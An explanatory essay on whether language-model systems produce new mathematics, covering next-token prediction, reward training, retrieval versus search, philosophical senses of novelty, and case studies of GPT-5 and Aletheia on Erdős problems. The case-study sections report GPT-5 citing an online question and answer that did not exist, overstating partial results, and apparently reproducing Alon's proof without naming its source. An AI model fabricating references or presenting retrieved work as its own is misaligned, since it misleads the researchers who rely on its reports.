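# Can language models create new mathematics? Retrieval, search and the meaning of new knowledge

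## Language models, search and evaluation functions

Some people think a language model, a program trained on an enormous body of human writing, can only give back what people put into it. Others think a system that generates many candidate answers and tests each one can find new results.

Current systems do some of each, often on the same problem, and telling the two apart takes some knowledge of the machinery.

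### What a language model does

A language model predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of "unbelievable" split into "un", "believ" and "able". The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. A paragraph takes about a hundred rounds. Liu writes the model as a function p_θ from finite sequences of tokens to probability distributions over the vocabulary. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large model has billions of them.

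Developers set the model's parameters by training it on real text. They compare its prediction at each point with the token that comes next, and adjust the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. They repeat this over a vast collection of books, web pages, computer code and research papers, which make up most of the training data.

A trained model can reproduce some of its training text nearly word for word. It can also handle sentences that appear nowhere in that text, though why it can do so is less settled. Ju and Dong (2026) argue in *AI for Mathematics* that the amount and variety of the text force the model to compress it into shared internal representations. They hypothesize that this compression produces, among other things, a general ability to reason.

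### Training by reward

Next-token prediction favours text that resembles the training data, whether or not the mathematics is correct. A later stage of training rewards correct answers instead. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the term used in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers started from a model that had learned only to predict text. At each training step, the model made sixteen attempts at each of 32 questions. A simple program compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the model's code against test cases. The model earned credit for a correct result and some for laying out its response in the required format, but none for the reasoning in between.

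The training rule then compares attempts at the same question. An attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and that four of the sixteen attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the parameters to make the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all sixteen are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about how to answer the question.

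Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer, and it began to interrupt itself, go back over earlier steps and try other approaches. The researchers had deliberately not shown it worked examples of this because they guessed that human patterns of reasoning might hold it back.

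At this stage the model learned from its own solutions, so it is inaccurate to say that training only teaches it to repeat what people wrote. But people supplied the questions and the answers, and this kind of reward can only strengthen something the model already manages occasionally.

Developers call a model with this training a reasoning model. Before it answers, it writes out a long stretch of working, called the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training through which models learn to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so an intermediate result, or a remark that the last step was wrong, changes what follows. This is already a small search in which the model evaluates its own steps, sometimes wrongly.

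### Tools

By itself, a language model can only produce text. Liu describes how developers get around this by surrounding the model with ordinary software, called the harness. The harness checks the model's output for requests, written in a fixed format, that contain a tool's name and input, such as a literature search for "quasi-complete local ring". It then runs the search, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. People in the field call the combination of model and harness an agent.

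Three tools matter most for language models doing mathematics. Literature search gives the model papers that it may not have seen in training or may not have retained. The mathematician Igor Pak, in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, called ChatGPT "fantastic" at finding references and connections that Google Scholar misses. Code execution lets the model test its ideas by computing a million cases. A proof assistant, which checks proofs mechanically, lets it find out whether its arguments hold.

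### The factors of 2^67 − 1

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents n for which, he said, 2^n − 1 is prime, meaning that no whole number divides it except 1 and itself. The list included 67. According to ProofWiki's *Composite Mersenne Number/Examples/M67*, Édouard Lucas demonstrated in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, but he did not find its factors. On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole of Columbia University presented them to the American Mathematical Society:

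147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

One of the two ways to get this equation today is *retrieval*, which means producing something already on record. A person can remember the factors or look them up, and a language model can produce them from its parameters or find them with a search tool. Because the equation appears in many histories and reference works, a large model very probably has it in its parameters.

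The other is *search*, which generates candidates and uses a test to decide which to keep. The *candidate space* is the set of everything the search could in principle produce, here the whole numbers that might divide 2^67 − 1. The *evaluation function* is the procedure that scores a candidate, here dividing 2^67 − 1 by it and checking for a remainder.

How long the search takes depends heavily on which candidates it includes. *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (Cole, 1903) starts from the well-known fact that any factor of 2^67 − 1 must be one more than a multiple of 67, then adds similar restrictions. Each restriction rules out more candidates, so the search reaches the smaller factor sooner.

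| Candidates, tried in increasing order | Place of 193,707,721 in the queue |
|---|---|
| Every whole number from 2 | 193,707,720th |
| Numbers of the form 134k + 1 | 1,445,580th |
| Numbers of the form 1608k + 1 or 1608k + 1207 | 240,930th |

Cole had other tests, each of which eliminated about half of the remaining candidates. He used them to search the first sixteen million numbers but found nothing, because the factor was twelve times as large as the last of them.

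He then changed the candidate space. If a number is the difference of two squares, x² − y², it factors as (x − y)(x + y), so he could look for x instead of a divisor. Known restrictions limited x to 48 evenly spaced series of numbers. In one of them, 1,323,536,760n + 1,160,932,384, his tests left n = 287, which gives x = 381,015,982,504. Subtracting the matching y, 380,822,274,783, gives the smaller factor, and adding it gives the larger.

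Cole retrieved theorems that other people had proved, used them to narrow the search space, and searched what was left. A computer can now do the whole job in a few seconds, according to MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole*, so a language model that can run code can use both retrieval and search.

The check is the same whether the factors came from memory, three years of work or a lucky guess. Anyone can multiply the nine-digit factor by the twelve-digit one on paper, and if a model recalls one digit wrongly, its answer fails the check. In a famous story, Cole gave his lecture in silence, worked out 2^67 − 1 on the blackboard, multiplied the two factors beside it and sat down to applause. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces the story to the mathematician E. T. Bell, whose history many historians distrust, and the society's *Bulletin* records no such scene. Unlike the lecture in the story,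 Cole's published paper sets out the search as well as the check.

The divisibility test doesn't show how close a candidate is to passing, so 193,707,720 fails in the same way as 12. Many other evaluation functions return a graded score, such as the number of points that a construction fits into a grid, or a chess program's estimate of which side is ahead. A graded score lets a search keep the better candidates and build on them, which is a large advantage over starting again each time.

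### Open problems and formal proofs

An open problem is a precise question that nobody is known to have answered. Liu points out that, unlike a competition problem, it comes with no guarantee that a solution exists or that known methods can reach it. The standard axioms may not even settle it, just as they don't settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

A conjecture is a statement that somebody has put forward as true without a proof. In the seventeenth century, Pierre de Fermat claimed that every number of the form 2^(2^m) + 1 is prime. The first five, 3, 5, 17, 257 and 65,537, are prime, but in 1732 Leonhard Euler showed that 641 divides the next one, 4,294,967,297. That number is a counterexample, a single case that refutes a general statement. It is also a witness, an object whose existence settles a question, as Cole's pair of factors does for Mersenne's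 claim about 67.

Even if Fermat had been right, no list of primes, however long, could have proved it. A general statement about infinitely many cases needs a proof, a chain of steps from accepted facts to the conclusion, and checking a proof is much harder than multiplying two numbers. Even experts can miss a flaw. Ju and Dong give the example of the Busemann–Petty problem, which is whether one symmetric convex body must have a smaller volume than another if its cross-sections through the centre are smaller in every direction. In 1994 the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, published a proof that the answer is no in every dimension from four upwards. The proof was wrong, and a 1999 paper showed that the answer in dimension four is yes.

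A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a program, called a proof assistant, can check every step. The most important proof assistant here is Lean, which dates from 2013. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which by December 2025 held more than 250,000 theorems for new proofs to build on. A small component of Lean called the kernel must accept every proof. In *Riemann con leche*, the Lean developer Breitner (2026) reports a short spike of bugs in Lean's kernel and in other checkers during 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Lean's developers advise users to run important proofs through several independently written checkers, because two programs are unlikely to share the same bug.

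Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A slip in a definition could turn a hard theorem into a trivial one, and Lean's kernel would still accept the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats checking the theorem's wording as separate from checking the proof. Once people have agreed on the statement, a proof assistant can check a proof as multiplication checked Cole's factors. It is a yes-or-no evaluation function over an unlimited space of candidates.

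### The position in December 2026

In January 2026 Ju and Dong called research-level reasoning an open problem, citing a model that scored 18.75% on the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems. In September OpenAI reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra. In April Quanta Magazine judged that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough", but by December AI systems had settled several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stressed that an exceptional mathematician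 had guided the system for months. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, ironically borrowed a dismissive 2021 name for language models. Systems built on language models can settle open problems, but people still disagree about what kind of achievement that is.

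## What counts as new knowledge in mathematics

Many arguments about AI proofs are about the meaning of "new". *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) states that models trained on human data "cannot generate knowledge outside of that data". Taken literally, this is false, because a model that can run code can multiply two random forty-digit numbers and return an equation that has almost certainly never been written down. Nobody would call that equation a discovery, so the sentence probably means something else. The paper then says that models do have new ideas, but only "through extrapolation, not discovery from first principles". That is a claim about how a model reaches a result, which is a separate question from whether the result was in the data.

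### Five senses of "new"

People who call a mathematical result new may mean any of these:

| Sense | The result passes if | What can pass and still disappoint |
|---|---|---|
| New to the model | the training data did not contain it | a theorem from a journal that the developers never collected |
| New to the record | nobody has published it | a proof that someone has kept in a drawer |
| New to mathematicians | nobody knows it, even from unpublished work | the product of two random forty-digit numbers |
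| Beyond routine | known methods, used in the usual way, would not reach it | an ingenious proof made entirely from familiar parts |
| New concept | it brings in a kind of object or idea that mathematics did not have | a definition that nobody has any use for |

A result can fail a test near the top of the table and pass one further down. For example, a student who proves a hard theorem alone, without having seen it before, has gone beyond routine work, even if the theorem was published a century ago. A result can also be in the record without any living mathematician knowing it. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) reports that AI search tools have found solutions to supposedly open problems in obscure papers.

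The only way to check whether a result is new to the record is to search for it and fail to find it. One crude test is whether the result is in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which describes a program for judging novelty, explains that this test wrongly counts as new both trivial statements that nobody has bothered to add and published theorems that nobody has formalized. Searching the journals works better, but *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) warns that a result may appear there under different terminology or follow from a more general theorem. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 groups of AI-written manuscripts from OpenAI and used "new" only relative to the literature examined, without claiming that nobody had found the results earlier.

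Unpublished work is even harder to rule out. For the First Proof project, eleven mathematicians contributed unpublished research problems so that a model could not look up the answers. If a contributor already had a solution, a model's solution to the same problem would be new to the published record but not to mathematicians.

What counts as routine depends on the date. In 1903 it took Cole a lot of skilled work to factor 2^67 − 1, and a computer now does it in seconds. *Beyond Correctness* treats a theorem as trivial if the automatic proof commands of 2026 can prove it unaided. People also distinguish routine from new work in different ways. Xie's grades are "new", "new combination", "incremental" and "unclear", and a proof can earn "new" for an unprecedented overall structure even if all its parts are classical. In the table above, such a proof would be beyond routine but would not necessarily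 contain a new concept.

### New to its maker and new in history

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2004) made a similar distinction about people in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. She calls an idea psychologically creative if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as we know, nobody has had it before. A twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve has had an imaginative idea, even though Shakespeare had it first. Historians care about historical creativity, but Boden argues that to find out how a mind produces ideas, one should study psychological creativity, because whether someone else had the idea doesn't affect how this person came up with it.

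She adds that we might hesitate to give the girl credit if an adult had been discussing the subject with her and had mentioned some of the key ideas. This condition matters a great deal for language models, because a model's training data may contain the pieces of a proof but not the proof itself.

Boden also distinguishes three ways of being creative. Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploring means finding something unnoticed within an existing style of thought, which she calls a conceptual space. Noughts and crosses is a small enough space that people have played every possible move, but nobody will ever exhaust chess or the limerick. Transforming changes the space itself, so that people can have thoughts that were previously inconceivable. Geometry without Euclid's parallel postulate is a mathematical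 example. People disagree about whether any AI system has done something comparable.

A conceptual space differs from a candidate space. When Cole stopped looking for divisors and started looking for two squares, he changed his candidate space completely. But the method was an old one and he stayed well within the number theory of his day, so in Boden's terms he was exploring an existing conceptual space.

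Boden thought a computer could easily produce combinations "till Kingdom come", and some programs could already change their own rules. Judging the results was harder, because people could not state their aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to apply them. Mathematics is partly an exception, since a proof assistant can check correctness. But it cannot assess a result's worth, which is part of Boden's definition of creativity but not of any of the five senses of "new". Klowden and Tao worry about a flood of AI-generated papers whose results are "technically correct and new" but add little to anyone's understanding.

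### The scandal of deduction

An old puzzle in philosophy is how a theorem can ever be new. A valid proof shows that its conclusion follows from the axioms, so the axioms already contained it, and the proof seems to have added nothing.

In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured the information in a statement by how many possibilities it rules out. In bits, this is −log₂ of the statement's probability. "This card is a heart" has probability 1/4, so it carries 2 bits. A logical truth holds in every possible case, so its probability is 1 and it carries 0 bits. When a proof is valid, the statement "if these axioms hold, then this theorem holds" is a logical truth, so it also carries 0 bits, even if the theorem is Fermat's Last Theorem.

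Some philosophers accepted that deduction produces nothing new. *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) quotes Carl Hempel's view that a theorem asserts "nothing that is objectively or theoretically new" compared with the axioms, though it may be psychologically new to us. Michael Dummett thought this was nonsense, since it would make mathematics "merely a matter of getting things down on paper". In the early 1970s the logician Jaakko Hintikka asked what the point of logic and mathematics is if deduction gives us no new information, and he called this puzzle the "scandal of deduction".

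The most promising reply is that working out consequences takes effort. Scott Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by noticing that it is 40² − 3². Far fewer can name the prime factors of 1591 when asked. The two questions have the same content, yet a person may be able to answer only the first. Aaronson suggests that much of what we call knowing is having a method that produces answers in a reasonable time.

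Abramsky (2014), in *Two Puzzles About Computation*, describes the benefit of computation as turning a description of something into the thing itself, in a form we can use. The phrase "the smallest prime factor of 2^67 − 1" already picked out exactly one number in Mersenne's day, but nobody wrote down that number, 193,707,721, until 1903. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* compares having only the description to owning a flat-packed table, which comes with every piece but can't be used until someone assembles it.

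D'Agostino and Floridi argue that even very simple logic can take effort. If you know that either the train is late or Anna is home, and that either the train is on time or Anna is home, it follows that Anna is home. To see this, you suppose that the train is late and work out what follows, then do the same supposing that it is on time. The premises contain neither supposition. They call such suppositions virtual information, and they measure how informative an argument is by how deeply it has to nest them. Each further level can double the number of cases, so thirty levels can mean about a billion. Hintikka's solution had treated this kind of logic as entirely uninformative, because a mechanical method can always settle whether a conclusion follows. D'Agostino (2014), in *Analytic Inference and the Informational Meaning of the Logical Operators*, objects that the method is very probably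 too slow to use in general.

Hempel could still say that all this only reflects how slowly we reason. Would an ideal reader of the axioms, who never made a mistake, never got tired and had unlimited paper, learn anything from a proof?

Even an ideal reader, who can derive consequences from axioms forever, can learn something from a proof. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether it follows from a given set of axioms. The ideal reader will eventually reach each theorem, but cannot tell, in general, whether a statement that hasn't appeared yet ever will. A proof shows that it will. Only a reader who had finished deriving every consequence, which is an infinite task, would learn nothing from proofs.

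Abramsky doubts that the resources a computation uses are the whole answer, because we first need to understand what the computation does for us, and he says that nobody has a satisfying theory of this. Even without one, a machine's proof can't be less new than Euler's just because its theorem already followed from axioms, since the same is true of every theorem that a person has proved.

### Every proof and every book

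A simple program with no mathematical ability would find every theorem that has a formal proof. A formal proof is a finite string of characters, and a proof assistant can check any string. The program goes through all strings of one character, then all strings of two, and so on, and keeps the ones that pass the check.

Finding proofs by checking every possible string of characters is hopeless in practice. With 100 characters to choose from, there are 100^n strings of length n. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang, shortest first, would still be partway through the strings of eighteen characters. Almost any formal proof of interest is far longer than that.

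*Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (DeDeo, 2024) describes a proof as a road map that spares its reader this kind of search. But someone may know how to write a proof and still be unable to complete it. DeDeo imagines that Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, fails for some thousand-digit number. One could prove the failure by subtracting every smaller prime from the number and showing that the difference is never prime. A student could write a program to do this, but the proof would list around 10^996 primes. DeDeo adds that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is right, many logical truths have no short proof at all.

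Jorge Luis Borges's 1941 story "The Library of Babel" describes a library that holds every possible book of 410 pages, each page having 40 lines of about 80 characters, in an alphabet of 25 symbols. Its 25^1,312,000 books include every correct proof that fits in one volume, along with a far larger number of proofs with one wrong line, as well as false refutations of the correct proofs. The library has no way to check which are correct. A catalogue doesn't help, because there are so many books that a shelf number would have to be, on average, about as long as the book. Finding the right volume is as hard as writing it, and a reader who found it by luck would still have to check it.

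Unless someone restricts its choices, a language model gives every token some probability of coming next, however small. So in the library's sense, even an untrained model contains every proof short enough for it to write. This does not show what the model can do, which depends on how probable training has made the good proofs, how many attempts are feasible, and whether something can pick out the correct ones.

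### What knowledge adds to a true statement

Philosophers have traditionally held that knowledge requires at least a true statement, someone who believes it, and a good reason for that belief. A true sentence in Borges's library isn't knowledge by this standard, because it has no reader and no reason behind it. Neither is a correct proof in a log file that nobody has opened, at least until a person reads it or a checker runs on it. Whether a model could itself know the theorem is a dispute about minds, but a mathematician who has worked through the proof knows it on any view.

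Mathematicians want more from a proof than reliability. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, uses randomly chosen numbers to test whether a large number is prime. A number that isn't prime has at most a one-in-four chance of passing each round, so its chance of passing fifty is below one in 10^30. That makes the test far more reliable than a long human proof. Yet Tanswell and Berg point out in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that people don't generally accept the test as a proof, although they do accept enormous computer calculations such as the one behind the four colour theorem. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran proposes that an expert should be able to become convinced just by considering a proof's steps. Tanswell and Berg hold that a language model's proof gives no mathematical justification before somebody has checked it, and they doubt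 that checking is enough. A further question is how to treat a correct proof that no person can follow.

### A rediscovery, a lost proof and a guess

Srinivasa Ramanujan, who was largely self-taught, worked out many results that European mathematicians had published decades earlier. The results were new to him and often far from routine, but they were not new to mathematics. We know roughly which books he had, so we can be fairly confident that he found these results himself. We can rarely be as confident about a language model, because the answer may have been in its training data. For this reason, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) accepts rediscovery as evidence of competence but not of creativity.

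Some cases fall between rediscovery and discovery. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* reports on AI attempts at questions about Banach spaces (often infinite-dimensional spaces whose points have a length). About 140 of its records concern questions already answered in the literature, and about 115 concern questions whose answers were implied there but, apparently, not stated. Records can overlap, so these are not counts of separate results. Implied answers raise the scandal of deduction on a small scale, and the same reply applies. The answer was new to the literature but routine if the missing step was obvious, whereas finding a hard step is what mathematicians normally do.

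A result can be on record without any living person knowing it. Archimedes found areas and volumes by imagining figures cut into infinitely thin slices, and explained how in a work that was later lost. Bonaventura Cavalieri published a related method in 1635. In 1906 the scholar Johan Heiberg recognised Archimedes's text under the writing of a medieval prayer book. Archimedes had the idea first, but no one in 1635 knew that, so Cavalieri's readers still learned something. By the same reasoning, an AI tool that finds a forgotten solution in an old journal adds to what mathematicians know, even though the solution was already on record.

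AI tools can also make it less clear what is already known. Klowden and Tao describe a website of open problems where volunteers used AI tools to note what the literature did or didn't contain. The tools then began to treat those notes as authoritative, which made it harder to find anything more.

Mersenne also made a correct guess. His list of exponents included 127 as well as 67, and Lucas proved in 1876 that 127 was right. Mersenne's statement about 127 may well have been new, but it came from the same list as his mistake about 67, and he gave no proof of either, so it is hard to say that he knew it. Klowden and Tao expect AI systems to produce more and more answers like this, correct but with nothing resembling a proof, and they want mathematicians to agree on how to cite them.

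A guess can quickly become knowledge if it comes with something to check. If Mersenne had guessed the two factors of 2^67 − 1, he could have multiplied them and known within an hour that 67 did not belong on his list of exponents n for which 2^n − 1 is prime.

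## Telling a new result from a retrieved one

A correct answer to a problem thought to be open may already have been published decades ago. OpenAI learned this publicly in October 2025, after Kevin Weil, one of its vice-presidents, announced on social media that its language model GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems, some curiosities and some central to their fields. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that labels each one open or solved.

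Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he didn't know about that already solved the ten problems. He explained that "open" on his site means only that he personally knows of no solution. Nusca (2025), in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*, reports that the post was taken down and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

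eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* quotes an earlier post in which Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, correctly wrote that the problems were "listed as open". Weil's version dropped "listed as" and added that they had been open for decades.

### What GPT-5 found

The search began when Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across problem 339 and thought it looked too easy to be open. He gave it to ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* He and Sellke then gave GPT-5 every problem marked open and told it to look for a solution despite the label. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) report in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that the model found solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others, identified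 a misprint in the statement of one, and proposed a new idea for problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though the model sometimes overstated partial results.

Finding these papers took more than matching words. Erdős and a co-author had stated problem 339 in a hundred-page paper that about 700 later works cite. A 1961 paper answers problem 1043 in a brief remark between two theorems, and that remark relies on an earlier paper in German. The solution to problem 515 was even harder to spot. The problem concerns integrals of a certain kind of function f, and the paper that settles it proves a more general theorem about "subharmonic" functions without mentioning Erdős or his question. A reader has to know that the logarithm of |f| is subharmonic and check that the paper's definition allows for points where f is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. GPT-5 identified the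 connection and showed Sawhney and Sellke which passages to check.

For problem 750, GPT-5 supplied a small step itself. Erdős asked for a network in which every group of m points contains almost m/2 points with no lines between them. A published result guarantees, for a suitable network, that nearly all of the m points split into two sides with no lines inside either side. GPT-5 added that the larger side is the set Erdős wanted, which is an easy step but not one a search engine would have supplied.

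### One new idea

Problem 848 is about sets of whole numbers up to some large N. For any two members a and b, including when a = b, ab + 1 must be divisible by a square larger than 1, such as 4, 9 or 25. The numbers that leave remainder 7 when divided by 25 form such a set, because 7 × 7 + 1 = 50 is a multiple of 25, and so do the numbers that leave remainder 18. Each set contains 4% of all whole numbers, and Erdős asked whether any such set can be larger.

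Wouter van Doorn, a commenter on Bloom's site, had already used the fact that every member must pass the test with itself. Only about 10.5% of numbers do, so no set can be larger than that. Another commenter, Stijn Cambie, had suggested where to tighten the argument, and Sawhney based his prompt on that suggestion. GPT-5's idea was to suppose that the set contains a single outsider b, meaning a number whose remainder is neither 7 nor 18, and to see what b does to everything else:

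- If a has remainder 7 or 18, then ab + 1 is not a multiple of 25, so it needs some other square factor. At most 37% of such numbers a have one, which comes to 2.9% of all whole numbers.
- If a is itself an outsider, then a² + 1 is not a multiple of 25 either, and the smallest square that can divide it is 169. That allows at most another 2.5%.

The total is about 5.5%, which is above 4%. But if b is even, ab + 1 is odd and cannot be a multiple of 4, so the total drops to 3.8%. A set of the largest possible size therefore contains no even outsider. GPT-5 tried to extend this to a full proof but made numerous errors. Sawhney and Sellke worked through the remaining cases and showed that Erdős's 4% is the maximum once N is large enough.

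Bubeck and colleagues describe the proof as a key step by GPT-5 between two layers of human mathematics. Apparently nobody had recorded that step before. Without the published transcript and the comments on Bloom's site, nobody could tell which part of the proof was the model's.

### Alon's proof

The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan had been curious for years about a question in coding theory, the study of error-correcting codes. It can be restated as a question about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. How many graphs on the same n points are needed so that every set of two or more points has an odd number of lines among them in at least one of the graphs? Picking graphs at random shows that n are enough.

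GPT-5 first answered that nobody could do much better than n. Its arguments were faulty, and one relied on an online question and answer that did not exist. When Guruswami and Gopalan challenged it, the model produced a correct and elegant proof that n/2 graphs, rounded down, are necessary. The proof used the Chevalley–Warning theorem, a classical result about polynomial equations. The two researchers then found, without the model, a way to do it with exactly that many. They believed they had a complete new solution, half of it produced by GPT-5.

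They soon learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same answer nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's half was identical to his. When someone later asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it gave the answer and named Alon's paper.

Bubeck and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 had apparently reproduced Alon's proof without identifying its source. That is the likelier explanation, but the evidence is not conclusive. If there is only one natural route to a result, two people working separately will find the same proof. GPT-5 also reached the proof only after several failures, and on other attempts it proved something weaker. But imperfect recall of a proof might produce the same pattern, so the failures are weak evidence either way.

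### Aletheia and the 700 problems

In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a larger test on Bloom's site, giving all 700 problems then marked open to Aletheia, an agent built on the Gemini language model (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia's checker, which reads proofs written in ordinary prose, accepted 212 answers. Mathematicians gave a definite verdict on 200 of them, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 correct.

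Of the 63 correct answers, 50 were correct answers to the wrong question. Aletheia had often picked the wrong one of two accepted meanings of a technical term, and sometimes the wording on the site, or in Erdős's own paper, was defective and made the problem trivial. That left thirteen:

| Outcome | Problems | What Aletheia did |
|---|---|---|
| New solution | 2 | solved the problem, apparently for the first time |
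| New partial solution | 2 | settled one of several questions within the problem |
| Rediscovery | 4 | worked out a solution that turned out to be in the literature |
| Literature find | 5 | pointed to a published solution |

The first two rows cover the four problems that the study credits to Aletheia alone. That number was once nine, and it fell only because the team and outside experts found earlier solutions in the literature, not because of mathematical mistakes. The team spent more effort searching the literature than checking proofs.

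A precedent can surface late, as happened with Problem 397. Aletheia found a simple counterexample, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with Harmonic's Aristotle system, later found the same one. Someone noticed only afterwards that the problem was a variant of a question from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition. Solutions to olympiad problems are widely available online, so this one may well have been in either model's training data.

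Feng and colleagues read the logs of Aletheia's reasoning on the four rediscovered problems and found no sign that it had copied a published solution. They point out that the model could still have reproduced a solution it absorbed during training, which the logs cannot show, and call this danger "subconscious plagiarism".

The four new results were modest. One followed immediately from published theorems, and the team judged that none deserved its own paper, though one later grew into a paper that mathematicians wrote with AI help. The team also thinks it plausible that people had already found all four without bothering to publish them. The problems in this study were mostly considered open because they were obscure.

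Other counts from early 2026 support this. Scientific American reported in February that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October, mostly by literature search. Its source was a public wiki of AI contributions started by the mathematician Terence Tao. The magazine credited language models with original proofs of previously unsolved problems, with little human input, in "at least two cases". Feng and colleagues counted eight such problems and two more solved in part. The magazine's count is probably lower because it used "original" more strictly. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of the Aletheia study who was partly responsible for four of the eight solutions, stresses that those four closely follow earlier human arguments.

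### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson coined the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for published facts that nobody has put together. His example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow sharply in the cold. One group of medical papers reported that people with the syndrome often had unusually thick blood and platelets that tended to clump. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less likely to clump. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson, who was not a doctor, read both and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small controlled trial published in 1989 found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease, but not in the others.

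Swanson's fish oil hypothesis was new, even though every fact behind it had already been published. Most of the Erdős finds are simpler, because one paper contained the whole answer and just hadn't been identified as a solution to the Erdős problem. Problems 515 and 750 are closer to Swanson's case, since somebody had to see that a theorem about one subject answered a question about another.

Even finding an existing solution saves work. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on problem 490 and recommended it to others before he discovered that somebody had solved it in 1976, in a paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". A failed search is useful too. Bloom, Tao and others began to post notes on the site saying that GPT-5 and similar models had looked for a solution to a problem and found none. A mathematician who reads such a note can be a little more confident that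 the problem is open, unless the tools have simply been repeating one another's notes, an issue that Klowden and Tao described.

### Can anyone refute a claim of novelty?

In the cases so far, people checked novelty by searching the literature. Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that this is inadequate, and that claims of discovery by language models are not yet rigorous scientific claims. He relies on Karl Popper's principle that evidence must be able to refute a scientific statement. Suppose a company says that its model discovered a theorem. A critic might try to refute this by finding the theorem in the training data, but companies keep much of that data private. Rerunning the experiment may be impossible because companies keep updating their models. The critic might suspect that a mathematician gave the model the main idea, but the conversation is usually unpublished. And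 because companies seldom report failures, the critic can't tell whether the model usually succeeds or failed a thousand times first.

Mossel wants four things made public before anyone accepts a discovery by an AI system as scientifically valid:

1. the code used to train the model;
2. the full training data, indexed and searchable;
3. the model's architecture and weights (its parameters);
4. the complete log of prompts and responses that led to the result.

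He treats missing data on failed attempts as a serious problem, but does not include it among the four demands.

The argument conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a theorem is new to the published record, which anyone can refute by producing an earlier paper. Bloom refuted Weil's announcement this way without seeing GPT-5's training data, and the Aletheia team's count of new results fell from nine to four in the same way. The second is that the model worked out the theorem itself. Alon's proof shows how hard that is to settle from outside, and for this claim Mossel's demands for the data and the transcript are reasonable.

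If a theorem is new to every expert, that is evidence both that the result is new and that the model did not retrieve it, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that nobody had written. The strength of this evidence depends on how many people would have known about an earlier proof. Number theorists have worked on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and a published proof could not have escaped all of them. Bubeck and colleagues say that "open", for a minor Erdős problem, roughly means that at least one mathematician searched the internet for a solution and did not find one.

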